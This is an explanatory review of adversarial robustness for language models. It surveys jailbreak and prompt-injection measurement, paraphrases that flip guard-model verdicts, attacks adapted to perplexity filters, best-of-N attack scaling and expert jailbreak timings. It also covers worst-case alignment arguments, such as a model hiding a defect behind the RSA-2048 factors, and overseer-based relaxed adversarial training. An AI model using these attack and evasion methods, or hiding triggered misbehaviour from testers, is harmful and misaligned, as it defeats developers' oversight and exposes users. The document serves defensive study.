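Better language models have made machine-written paraphrases more trustworthy. Faghih and colleagues had a model paraphrase questions, rejected any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, and kept those that passed both a model judge and a separate test of whether each sentence implied the other. People checked about 1,250 pairs and judged that the two questions had the same meaning in 92% to 98% of them. Even a 2% error rate matters for a worst-case target, because searching for the worst member of the set will tend to turn up paraphrases that don't belong in it.

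Developers can also train on such sets. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) studied guard models, which judge whether another model's answer is safe. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, although both are refusals. Across six guards, at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict for 36% to 75% of the answers the guard had confidently called unsafe, and for under 1% of those it had confidently called safe. The unsafe group seems to have been small, but an attacker would look for reversals from unsafe to safe.

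Pinneri and Louizos trained each guard to give all the paraphrases of an answer the same score. When the shared target was the average score, reversals almost disappeared, but largely because the guards began calling nearly everything safe. A more cautious target, which depends on how the scores are spread and usually lies below the middle, reduced reversals by 45% to 81% and raised accuracy for five of the six guards. Results were mixed on styles not seen in training, such as legalese and pirate talk. For two of the larger guards, reversals of confident "unsafe" verdicts became rarer, while reversals of confident "safe" verdicts rose from 6% to 10% and from 19% to 27%.

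A test for consistency should therefore include changes that ought to alter the answer. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes such a test, with 25 paraphrases and 15 meaning-changing edits for each of 209 questions, all checked by three model judges. For the mail assistant, the meaning-changing edits would include messages with verified authorisation.

### Projected Displacement

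In 2025, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, proposed a way to build a set for images without a learned judge. Their measure, Projected Displacement, depends on how far a change moves a picture towards known examples of another class. For a picture x and a stored picture x̃ of a different class, let u be the direction from x to x̃. The threat of a change δ is

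$$d(x,\delta)=\max_{\tilde x}\ \frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{\beta\,\|\tilde x-x\|_2}$$

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance that δ covers in the direction u. With the default β = ½, a change that goes halfway towards some stored picture has a threat of at least 1. Random noise can be large and still score low, because it doesn't head towards any picture in particular. The default uses 50 stored pictures per class, which gives 49,950 directions for a photograph in the 1,000-class ImageNet collection. Each direction contributes one linear inequality, so the set of changes below a given threat is convex, and existing attack programs can search it.

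The paper illustrates Projected Displacement with four alterations to a photograph of a rose hip, all of the same ℓ∞ size. Extra colour saturation scores 0.38, noise 0.82 and motion blur 1.30, while a change that turns the picture into another class scores 3.16. This order is sensible, but a cut-off of 1 would exclude the harmless blur. Across 30 kinds of corruption at five strengths, Projected Displacement separated most harmless corruptions from changes of class, which the ℓ∞ norm could not do. A learned measure called DreamSim did about as well, but learned measures can be attacked adversarially. These comparisons use each corruption's average threat over 5,000 pictures, so individual pictures may still fall on the wrong side of a cut-off.

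Muthukumar and colleagues then attacked six leading ImageNet classifiers at an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, and again after removing changes with a high threat. The best network's robust accuracy rose from 25% to 32%, and another's from 4% to 17%. A smaller set is easier to defend, so an increase was expected and doesn't prove that the removed changes were the unsafe ones. The attack program also looked for failures in the ordinary ball and then moved them into the smaller set, so an attack designed for that set would probably find more.

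In an idealised version of the measure, which uses every true class boundary, Muthukumar and colleagues prove that the correct labelling is always robust, so robustness and accuracy don't conflict. But knowing every boundary amounts to having a perfect classifier, the same obstacle that Tramèr and colleagues' Lemma 4 describes for distances. The practical version relies only on its stored examples, so an attacker could change a picture's class in a way that resembles none of them. It also wouldn't carry over easily to the mail assistant, because the authorised request and the impostor's can be word for word identical, leaving no distance to measure.

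### Deciding whether an output is a failure

A semantic set still needs a failure specification, which is hard to write for open-ended text. Suppose the assistant replies, "I can't share Maria's salary, but it is above the usual range for her grade." People would disagree about whether that is a refusal or a leak.

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues argued that this is a step backwards for the field. Software could count an image classifier's wrong labels, but "harmful" text has no formal definition. It isn't even clear what counts as an attack, since a model that obeys "please repeat" followed by harmful text has revealed no new weakness. They acknowledge the opposing view that jailbreaks are conceptually simpler than image attacks because the unwanted behaviour is the same in every context. That is true of the "purple"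 rule, but not of a rule that forbids sending the payroll file only when an outsider asks for it.

Researchers usually leave the decision to another language model, and Rando and colleagues list several ways this goes wrong. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. An attack may fool the judge as well as the model. A defence that filters its outputs with the same judge will get a perfect score by definition.

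*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges against 6,642 human labels and found that, on average, they did only slightly better than chance at telling harmful answers from harmless ones. The sample was deliberately difficult, containing only answers that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful, so the result doesn't mean that judges are near chance on ordinary refusals. The human labels were fairly consistent, with 95% agreement in a check of 90 assignments. But the labellers judged only whether the model complied and ignored whether its instructions would work, so a recipe for a bomb that could never explode would still be labelled harmful.

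Judging errors matter more when an attacker can make many attempts. One attack in the study samples up to 10,000 answers per request and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful. If that judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, independently each time, 10,000 harmless answers will produce about ten false alarms, and the attack will almost certainly appear to succeed against a model that gave only harmless answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends scaling reported success rates by the share of flagged answers that people confirm as harmful. This corrects the average success rate, but a single confirmed failure is enough to refute a worst-case guarantee, so somebody has to read the flagged answer.

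## Can the set be defined by what a real attacker can afford?

Norm balls and semantic sets both begin with an input and limit how it may change, whoever is changing it. Security engineers usually begin with the attacker. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, tried to bring that habit to machine learning. They sorted attackers by how much freedom they have over the input:

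| Kind of freedom | What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Alter a given input so that nobody could tell | None that they found compelling |
| Content-preserving change | Alter a given input visibly, as long as its content survives | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Make any input that looks real to a person | A disguise that has to get past both a face-recognition camera and a guard |
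| Content-constrained input | Make any input that carries a particular payload | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Make any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

In the boxing example, the attacker can crop the picture or even film a television screen, because the viewers are on the attacker's side and will tolerate it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes and found no convincing case. Subtle changes can help, for instance by letting an attack run longer before anyone notices, but an attacker who can't make changes invisible can make visible ones or start from a different input.

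Gilmer and colleagues concluded that papers on defences had mostly considered "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern". Well over fifty papers used the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random test example and may change it by up to ε. The most common justification was that someone might subtly alter a stop sign to make a self-driving car crash. But that person could knock the sign over instead, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. This criticism applies only to research that claims a security purpose, and Gilmer and colleagues accept that there are other reasons to study small perturbations.

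For the mail assistant, an outsider's email is an unconstrained input if nobody reads it before the assistant does. If the user might also read the email, it has to look unsuspicious. A jailbreak is content-constrained because the attacker wants an answer to a particular question. The attacker doesn't care in any of these cases how far the message is from some earlier one.

### Limits other than distance

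According to Schwinn and colleagues, limits on an attacker describe what real attackers can't do and keep a test from being trivial, because an attacker who may change an image without limit can fool any classifier. Threat models for language models usually don't limit how far an attacker may change the input. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolkit for testing such models, instead records the number of queries, the time taken and the amount of computation. It also separates the effort of finding an attack from the effort of repeating it until it works. A cap on messages per account stops an attack that needs thousands of messages and no preparation, but not one that needs hours of preparation and a single message.

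The attacker's knowledge also matters, and can range from full access to the model and its defences to no access at all. Someone with a copy of the model can search for attacks on their own computer, where the operator of the service can't see the attempts. Schwinn and colleagues warn against relying on secrecy, because a defence that depends on it fails once the details leak. A cautious developer would therefore assume that attackers know how the system works and are limited only by what they can spend.

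Developers can enforce some limits but have to estimate others. A mail server can cap the messages from one sender, but nobody can cap the computation on an attacker's own machines. Fluency is a limit that a developer can enforce, with a filter that rejects text unlike natural language. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, built one by counting how often each token follows each other token in a collection of a trillion. Their filter slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt and computes its perplexity:

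$$\mathrm{PPL}=\Big(\prod_{i=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_i\mid w_{i-1})}\Big)^{1/7}$$

Here P is the share of the time that token wᵢ followed token wᵢ₋₁ in the collection, so rarer pairs give a higher perplexity. The limit is 38,276, chosen so that 99.9% of ordinary text passes.

This set has some of the practical advantages of a norm ball, because software can check membership with a table lookup. The filter blocked the two most successful attacks almost completely until the researchers adapted them to it. After that, the strongest attack succeeded 82% of the time on average over ten models, compared with 89% without the filter. The next strongest attack's success rate fell from 28% to 24%, and the rates of the two weakest stayed the same. The strongest attack also needed the least computation. So the fluency filter excludes a lot of strange text but leaves a determined attacker nearly as successful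 as before. If it rejected one ordinary prompt in 1,000, a service that receives a billion a day would reject a million of them.

### The arithmetic of attempts

If every try has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

Suppose one hostile email in 1,000 succeeds against the mail assistant. The assistant would probably pass a test of a few dozen such emails. Over 1,000 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 63%, and over 5,000 it is more than 99%. To keep the risk over 1,000 tries to 1%, the developer would have to reduce the chance per try to about one in 100,000.

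Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, saw a similar effect without using any attack. They gave Llama 2, a model from 2023, 50 harmful requests in their original wording. With one answer per request, none counted as a success. With 100 answers per request, a check for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, while a stricter language-model judge counted 25. The true figure is uncertain because some of the answers were incoherent or off topic, and nobody had compared the stricter judge's verdicts with people's. Still, one refusal was clearly poor evidence that the model would refuse the same request in all of the next hundred answers.

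The number of tries can also change which attack looks stronger. On one model, Nguyen and colleagues found one attack 32 percentage points ahead of another, but it fell 50 points behind when they changed how many tries each attack got and how the tries were arranged. *Fair ASR* (2026) gives all attacks the same number of calls to the target and reports the success rate at every number up to that limit. Nguyen and colleagues point out, though, that equal numbers of calls need not mean equal computation. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) instead gives less credit for a success that took more queries. This yields a single score for ranking attacks, but a developer can't tell from it whether a particular attacker has the resources to run any of them.

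### Requests of unequal difficulty

The simple formula goes wrong when some requests are much harder to break than others. According to VentureBeat, a single prompt injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time in a test where the model operated a graphical interface. If every scenario had shared that chance, 24 attempts would have broken 99% of them. Instead, 200 attempts broke 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

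Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for such differences. They assume that each harmful request has its own success chance, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. After many attempts N, the share of requests that the attacker has broken is then approximately

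$$\mathrm{ASR}@N\approx 1-c\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where c depends on α and β. The share still holding out follows a power law, and doubling the attempts multiplies it by 2 to the power of −α. When α is small, many requests have a success chance close to zero, and extra attempts achieve little. A larger α means that risk grows faster. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but its formula leaves no doubt.)

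The fitted parameters imply a single-attempt success rate of 27% for one attack on GPT-4.1-mini and 15% for another. But the second attack has a higher α (0.37, compared with 0.16), and it had overtaken the first by the 15th attempt. After 1,000 attempts, the measured success rates were 75% for the first and 93% for the second. The first attack is the bigger concern for a developer who expects casual misuse, and the second for one who expects automated probing.

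With only 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts to within 1.7 percentage points on average, across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Predictions made by putting each request's observed rate into the simple formula were off by 12 points. One reason is that the formula gives a request with no successes in 100 attempts zero chance of success in 1,000.

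They also turn the formula round to define Budget@τ, the number of attempts needed to break a share τ of the requests. If a share sₙ has fallen within n attempts,

$$\mathrm{Budget}@\tau\approx n\left(\frac{1-s_n}{1-\tau}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

In three tests with τ = 95%, using 200 attempts per request, the predictions were 466, 382 and 197. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

Those tests extrapolate only a short way. Over longer extrapolations, the exponent 1/α makes small errors in α serious. The attack with α = 0.16 would need roughly 22 million attempts to reach 95%, but with α = 0.15 the same calculation gives 44 million. The attack may also never reach 95%. Feng and colleagues describe a version of the model in which a filter makes some requests impossible to break, so the curve levels off below 100%. The Beta distribution passed a statistical check in 9 of the 12 combinations.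 *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a case that the distribution could not fit, in which the attack broke some requests on nearly every attempt and many others only rarely.

Even a perfect estimate of Budget@95% could mislead a developer, because it depends mostly on the requests that are hardest to break. The attack that needs 22 million attempts to reach a 95% success rate breaks about a quarter of the requests on the first try. An office that wants to prevent even a single leak would learn more from Budget@1%, or from the effort required by the easiest known way to get the file.

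### Risk-compute curves

Counting an attacker's attempts ignores how much computation each one takes. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) borrow the term "work factor" from computer security, where it means the computation needed to break a system. They let each attack run for up to ten steps and add up the arithmetic operations used by the attacker's tools, the target model and the judge. They then plot the share of requests on which attacks succeed against the average computation used, which gives a risk-compute curve. The curve can be summarised by the amount of computation at which attacks have succeeded on half of the requests.

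They tested ten open models with three attacks of very different cost. Four of the models are successive stages in the training of Tülu 3, which has 8 billion parameters. The table gives the computation needed to break half of 200 harmful requests, in trillions of operations per request:

| Training stage | Most expensive attack | Middle attack | Cheapest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment training | 59 | 11 | 9 |
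| After training on example answers | Never reached | Never reached | 52 |
| After training on preferences between answers | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 504 | 72 | 26 |

Alignment training therefore helped a great deal at first, but later stages reversed part of the gain. The attack that required the fewest resources succeeded within ten steps 50% of the time after the first of these stages, 67% after the second and 90% after the third. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the preference data contained too few adversarial examples and that rewards for correct answers made careful refusals a lower priority. A developer who tested only an intermediate version would overestimate the resources needed to attack the released one.

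Training aimed specifically at safety also had mixed effects. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it lowered the middle attack's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised the most expensive attack's from 36% to 67%. Within the safety-trained model, the cost of breaking half of the requests varied about fivefold between categories of harm, with harassment the highest and cybercrime the lowest. An average over categories would therefore overstate the cost to attackers who mostly want help with cybercrime.

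Larger models were harder to attack, but mainly with the method that used the most computation. Going from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to the 7-billion-parameter one raised the computation needed twentyfold for that method, but less than threefold for the method that used the least, which still succeeded on 94% of requests. Since an attacker can choose the method that uses the least computation, that method determines how much protection the defence gives.

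The attacks also need very little compute in absolute terms. The most compute-intensive one took 3 to 10 hours on a single graphics card for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request. The curves are useful for comparing models, but three minutes of computing would deter almost nobody. The results come from small models, with at most ten steps per attack and no attempt to adapt the attacks to the defences, so a more patient attacker would probably do better. *TRACE* (2026) divides an attacker's average spending by the success rate to get a cost per successful jailbreak, then rates a defence by how many times it multiplies that cost. A tenfold increase is much less impressive if a jailbreak originally took a second than if it took a week.

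Expert time may be the scarce resource in attacking the best-defended commercial systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests took 10 minutes on the earlier system and more than 7 hours on the later one. AISI had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and it saw much less progress in defences outside biology and for models with published weights. More capable models were not noticeably more robust, and the effort companies put into their defences seemed to matter far more.

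### Why a budget target goes stale

An attacker budget resembles the Γ of a budgeted set, since both stop the adversary short of the worst conceivable case. But Γ limits the input, so its guarantee holds however the adversary finds the worst case. An attacker budget B limits the search for the input. The uncertainty set it produces is something like

$$U(\theta,B,t)=\{x:\ \text{an attacker of model }\theta\text{ with budget }B\text{ could find }x\text{ by time }t\}$$

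This set depends on the model θ. Retraining changes which inputs an attacker will find, so a developer can't write the set down first and then train against it. The set also grows over time, even if the model and the budget stay the same, because people invent better search methods. The fluency limit is closer to Γ because it stays fixed. In ten years the filter will still reject the text it rejects today, although attackers may get better at finding harmful prompts among the text it accepts.

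Suppose breaking a system costs ten times what the relevant attackers can spend. If that cost halved every six months, the margin would last about 20 months, and even the improvement from 10 minutes to 7 hours would be gone in under three years. That rate is only an illustration, and real costs may well fall in jumps. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert work measured a year earlier may overstate what an attack now requires. Once somebody publishes a working attack, everyone else only has to copy it until the developer fixes the weakness.

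Schwinn and colleagues propose simpler tests but acknowledge a related objection, that rapid progress in AI could soon make the results obsolete. Many attacks use one language model to break another, so better models also make better attackers. The measured cost of an attack can also be too high from the start, because testers may have missed a cheaper one. In 2025, Schwinn and colleagues noted that skilled people were still better than automated attacks at breaking language models. A developer who relied on automated tests alone would have overestimated the cost of an attack.

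### Setting a budget and revising it

A developer needs some idea of who might attack, what success would be worth to them and what each attempt costs. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that developers should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, and that perfect robustness is unnecessary.

Suppose an outsider would spend £1,000 to get the payroll file, and each hostile email costs a penny, so they can send 100,000 emails. If the emails succeed independently and the office will accept a 1% risk of a leak, each email's chance of success must be no more than about one in 10 million. Confirming that by random testing would take some 30 million tests without a failure. Now suppose the mail server blocks a sender after ten hostile messages, and a convincing new identity costs £5. The same £1,000 pays for slightly under 2,000 emails, so the acceptable chance per email rises about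 fiftyfold, to one in 200,000, without any change to the model. This depends on the server being able to recognise hostile messages.

How much a cap on attempts helps depends on the model and the attack. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that a cap protected stronger models considerably but did little for weaker ones. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, found that successful attacks on frontier models usually worked within the first one or two refinements, so a cap would have to be very low to stop them. The less adaptive attacks in the same study succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, even with about 50,000 attempts on each model, so a cap would hardly have been necessary against them. The office would have to test its assistant against attackers who adapt before relying on a cap.

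Since costs vary between attacks and between kinds of harm, a useful target would name the harm and the cost of the cheapest known attack. The office might require, for example, that no method known in December can extract the payroll file for less than £10,000. The date matters as much as the price, so the office would need to repeat the test after every model update, after the publication of a relevant attack, and at fixed intervals in case it had missed one. In a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use), the developer could list the attacker's assumed budget as one of the assumptions that might stop being true. AISI published an example of such a case for misuse safeguards in 2025.

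Revising the budget works best when the defender can respond to new attacks. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker has to move first, because the defender can collect the attacks and train on them. The company behind a hosted assistant is partly in that position. It can watch for new attacks and fix the model within days, so the attacker budget it assumes only has to hold until the next fix. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies. AISI notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove such a model's refusals and that the developer can't repair weaknesses found later. The budget this developer assumes would have to cover every method anyone invents for as long as people keep the files, which in practice is little different from assuming no limit.

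## Does alignment need a guarantee over every input, and can one be had?

An attacker with no limit on time, money or knowledge can find any input that exists. Planning for such an attacker means using the widest of the mail assistant's four sets, the set of all strings. Some alignment researchers want a guarantee over that set even if nobody attacks. Their main argument, from Paul Christiano, concerns systems far more capable than an office assistant.

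### The argument from irreversible failure

Christiano starts from the possibility that a powerful AI system could quickly cause irreversible damage. If every mistake is small, a developer can release a system, see where it goes wrong and retrain it. This approach fails if a single mistake can't be undone, or if it disables the means of correcting it.

He adds that deployment will reach inputs that training didn't, either because the situation is new or because it is so rare that it never came up. Hubinger, in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, considers a simple model of rare failures. Suppose a system has the same unknown chance of behaving acceptably at every step, every value of that chance is equally plausible at the outset, and the system has behaved acceptably in all n steps of training. The probability of at least one unacceptable act in m steps of deployment is then

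$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

If deployment lasts as long as training, this is about one half. If it lasts a thousand times as long, it is 99.9%. To get it down to 1%, training would have to last 99 times as long as deployment. Treating every value as equally plausible is pessimistic, and a developer with other evidence could start from a more favorable assumption. But the model also assumes that deployment looks just like training, which is optimistic.

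If both premises hold, the system must not fail catastrophically on any input it will actually receive, so good average performance isn't enough. This requirement doesn't extend to all strings, since the system will never receive most strings of 1,000 characters. The reason to use the set of all strings is that nobody can say beforehand which inputs the system will receive. A developer who could show this convincingly could use a smaller set.

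The argument also depends on how bad the failure is. An office can't undo the leak of a payroll file, but it can survive the leak and change the assistant's settings the next day. Daniel Ziegler led an experiment on this problem. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, he told Filan that the outcome to rule out completely is AI systems permanently taking control from humanity. He thought a low rate of more recoverable failures might be tolerable.

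### Failures that the guarantee has to cover

Christiano calls a failure malign if the system stays competent but works towards a goal that nobody intended, and benign if it meets a situation it can't handle and performs badly. He considers it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case.

A benign failure can still help an outside attacker. If a hostile email tricks the mail assistant into sending the payroll file, the failure is benign in this sense because the assistant isn't pursuing an aim of its own. A guarantee against malign failures could therefore hold even though the office lost its file. Such a guarantee covers what the system is trying to do, which most jailbreak and prompt injection research doesn't measure.

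The distinction between the two kinds is not always clear. A system might predict what a person wants and then search through every possible plan for the one that scores best. A slight error in the prediction is only incompetence, but the search will tend to select plans that score well because of the error, and the result may look much like a system with the wrong goal. Christiano hopes to keep the distinction clear by aiming for corrigible systems, which let people correct them or switch them off, but he describes this hope as highly speculative.

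Hubinger takes from Christiano a more general term for what the guarantee should cover, acceptability. It has to meet two conditions. If the model always behaves acceptably and also earns a high reward on average, its developers can be happy with it. And requiring acceptable behaviour everywhere must not make a hard training problem much harder. Written as an optimization problem, with R for the reward and A equal to 1 when the behaviour is acceptable, the target is

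$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E_{x\sim D}[\,R(\theta,x)\,]\quad\text{subject to}\quad A(\theta,x)=1\ \text{ for every input }x$$

Only the constraint has to hold in the worst case. The objective is still an average, so the model may be mediocre on strange inputs as long as its behavior is acceptable. Honest mistakes and doing nothing both count as acceptable, so refusing too often lowers the reward without violating the guarantee.

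Meeting one condition tends to make the other harder to meet. An assistant can easily obey "Never attach the payroll file" and still give away the customer contracts. "Never do anything the user would object to" covers most of what we would worry about, but getting an assistant to obey it is nearly as hard as aligning it completely. Hubinger suggests that acceptability might include corrigibility and not deceiving people.

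### Why an easy property might be cheap to guarantee

How hard it is to guarantee a property over every input depends on the property. Some properties hold for almost any model, including one with random weights, which produces gibberish and certainly doesn't carry out plans. If a property is this easy to satisfy and the task uses nearly all of the model's capacity, adding the property may require only a slightly bigger model.

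Slack also makes proofs easier. Suppose a model is safe as long as some internal score stays below 100, and a proof method overestimates the worst-case score by a factor of two. If the true worst case is 40, the method gives an upper bound of 80, which proves the model is safe. If the true worst case is 90, the bound is 180, so the method can't show that the model is safe even though it is.

It is disputed whether the properties that matter have any slack. It would be hard to train a model that is excellent at arithmetic but believes that 51 is prime, because so much else it has learned contradicts this. Accepting correction could be similarly hard to train. A system that is good at finishing tasks has, in some sense, a standing reason to avoid being switched off, and training would have to override that reason in every situation.

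### Reasons for assuming the worst

People who work on AI safety often assume the worst case. They have several reasons for this, which are easy to confuse, and only some of them support requiring a guarantee over every input.

The best reason to want a guarantee over every input is an opponent who is looking for a weak spot, however small. This reason supports covering every input the opponent can find and send.

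A different reason to expect a bad outcome is that if most of the models training could produce have the wrong goals, training will probably produce one of those. But this is only a probability. If half of the possible models were fine, the developer would have an even chance of getting a good one, but no chance if an opponent chose the model. Treating these two arguments as one makes the situation look more hopeless than the second argument warrants.

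Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message, mainly because the assumption is simple and a method that works under it will also work in easier conditions. The set of all inputs appeals to researchers for the same reasons. But failing to get a guarantee over all inputs is only weak evidence that no guarantee is possible over a smaller set.

Other reasons for caution have little to do with the choice of an uncertainty set, and none of them requires a system to be safe on every possible string. If a hundred independent accidents each have a 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 63%, which is a good reason to work through a long list of accidents. People underestimate how long projects take and how much goes wrong, which supports a safety margin. And someone who thinks AI will probably go well may still work on the pessimistic scenarios, because extra effort is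 most likely to change the outcome there.

### The limits of searching

Adversarial training is the obvious way to pursue such a guarantee, but some failures may always be too hard to find. Suppose that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. A developer who searches for a month finds 20 failures, and searching a thousand times as long finds only about ten more. Deployment may amount to a vastly larger search, and some failures that the developer never reached will appear there.

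Hubinger describes a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest. Nobody had found those factors when he was writing, so no tester could write the input, and the model would pass every test. If somebody published the factors, the model could easily recognise them, because checking them takes a single multiplication. The same problem arises with any condition that is easier to check than to bring about. A simpler example is the date, if the model can tell from its input that training must be over.

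Several changes would make the search easier. Testers could use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to see where to look. They could count it as a failure when the model reasons in a way that would lead to disaster in other circumstances, even if it causes none in the test. They could also simplify what the model observes, so that fake situations are easier to construct, or let the adversary alter the model's internal activations, as in latent adversarial training.

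These all improve the search, but a critic can fairly reply that a guarantee needs more. A single missed failure can cause a catastrophe, so the developer has to find every failure and also have a strong argument that none remain.

### Descriptions in place of inputs

Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training to deal with inputs that nobody can write down. The adversary only has to describe an input, and Hubinger calls this description a pseudo-input. For example, the adversary can write "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. An overseer, perhaps people working with AI assistants, then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on an input that fits the description.

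The adversary must be able to easily find a description that exposes a bad model, and a good model must be able to behave acceptably under every description. The second requirement rules out descriptions such as "an input that would make this model want to kill everyone", which already include the failure being tested for.

Instead of banning such descriptions, Hubinger proposes to weight each one by how likely it is to come true. For a description α, the penalty is roughly

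$$\Pr[\,x\text{ fits }\alpha\,]\;\times\;\Pr[\,\text{model is unacceptable on }x\mid x\text{ fits }\alpha\,]$$

where x is an input from deployment. If one input in 1,000 will fit α, and the model would misbehave on half of those, α contributes 0.05%. For the description that assumes the failure, the second factor is 1 by definition, but the first is tiny if the model is in fact safe. The price of this change is that the target becomes a probability of failure in deployment. It is no longer a guarantee over all strings, and it depends on a good estimate of what deployment will contain.

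The second factor is the hard one because no one can run the model on an input that no one can write, so the overseer has to work out from the model's internals what it would do. Hubinger also wants the overseer to be an enhanced version of the model itself, so that it notices whatever the model would notice, but this means a bad model could be overseeing itself. He suggests using an older, trusted version as the overseer and, if something looks wrong, searching back through the training history for the step at which it appeared. This was a research plan, and it relies on interpretability tools that still work when a model tries to mislead them.

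### Verification

A verifier tries to prove that no bad input exists. The crudest proof would list every input and show that the model behaves well on each, but it would be impossibly long. Practical methods shorten the proof by assuming a stronger adversary. For instance, the method that tracks ranges of values through an image classifier lets the adversary pick any combination of values within those ranges, including combinations that no picture produces. If this adversary can't cause a failure, no real picture can.

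Verifying any model that does something interesting is extremely demanding. A more basic obstacle is specifying what to verify, because nobody can write a formula for "unacceptable". Christiano's partial answers all replace the formula with a learned judge. One is to build a slow, careful model of the human overseer and verify the fast model against it. The slow model can use a lot of compute because it never has to run in deployment. Another is to start with a simple judge that people trust, then use each verified system to help build the judge for the next one.

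Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that verification methods usually assume fast and unlimited access to the specification, but this specification would be slow and resource-intensive to consult. He expected a worst-case guarantee to need orders of magnitude more consultations than training does, with the gap growing as the environment becomes more complicated. Christiano replied that a judge somewhat slower than the model should make verification only somewhat slower, and that verifying an easy property might add little to the work of a hard task. Shah accepted that his objection wouldn't always apply and so wasn't a clear obstacle. That seems right, and Christiano's reply seems inconclusive too, since neither had an example involving a large model and a property that mattered.

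They had a similar exchange about interpretability. Christiano argued that a malign failure needs intelligence, and that only training makes a model intelligent, so the parts responsible must already be doing something on the training data. Inspectors could then look for them there, without having to imagine every possible input. The argument allows for models that also behave intelligently outside their training data. Shah at first thought it assumed otherwise, and he doubted that assumption. Even if Christiano is right, the inspectors still have to recognise what they are looking at.

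### Redwood's injury classifier

In 2022 the safety organisation Redwood Research tested how far adversarial training could go towards such a guarantee, in a project Christiano had proposed. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues gave a language model three sentences of a story and had it write a fourth, which must never introduce an injury to any character. An injury stood for a catastrophe. Attackers could write any text they liked.

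Ziegler and colleagues left the story-writing model unchanged and added a second, much smaller model, with 304 million parameters, to estimate the chance that a proposed sentence contained an injury. If the estimate was too high, the system discarded the sentence and the story-writing model wrote another. They trained this classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, then added examples it had misclassified in three rounds. Contractors wrote the first round by hand, and GPT-3 paraphrased those examples for the second. For the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the injury score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

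The system rejected any sentence with an estimated chance of injury above about 0.2%, a cut-off so strict that it discarded roughly a quarter of harmless snippets. Yet raters who compared filtered with unfiltered sentences preferred the filtered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss in quality. Story writing has slack because a story can continue in many harmless ways, so rejecting some of them does little damage. The mail assistant has less slack, since there is no substitute for sending the accountants the file they need.

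On ordinary text the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, and it had missed the same number before any adversarial training. Attackers did need longer to fool it afterwards. The table gives the average time that contractors took to find one failure:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

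Doubling an attacker's work is a gain, but it is far from a guarantee. Ziegler (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, wrote that the project "fell well short" of its aim and that Redwood's first announcement had been too positive. A colleague using the tool needed about 40 minutes to produce a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, to which the classifier gave a 0.10% chance of describing an injury.

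Ziegler blamed much of this on how the team had run the project. Contractors had mostly submitted borderline cases, such as a vague hint that someone's throat had been cut the day before, so the classifier never trained on blatant ones. The team had updated the classifier only once while collecting the final batch, which let contractors reuse a few tricks. The classifier may also have learned to spot the style of the attacks without getting better at spotting injuries. And it was too small to learn much from a few thousand examples.

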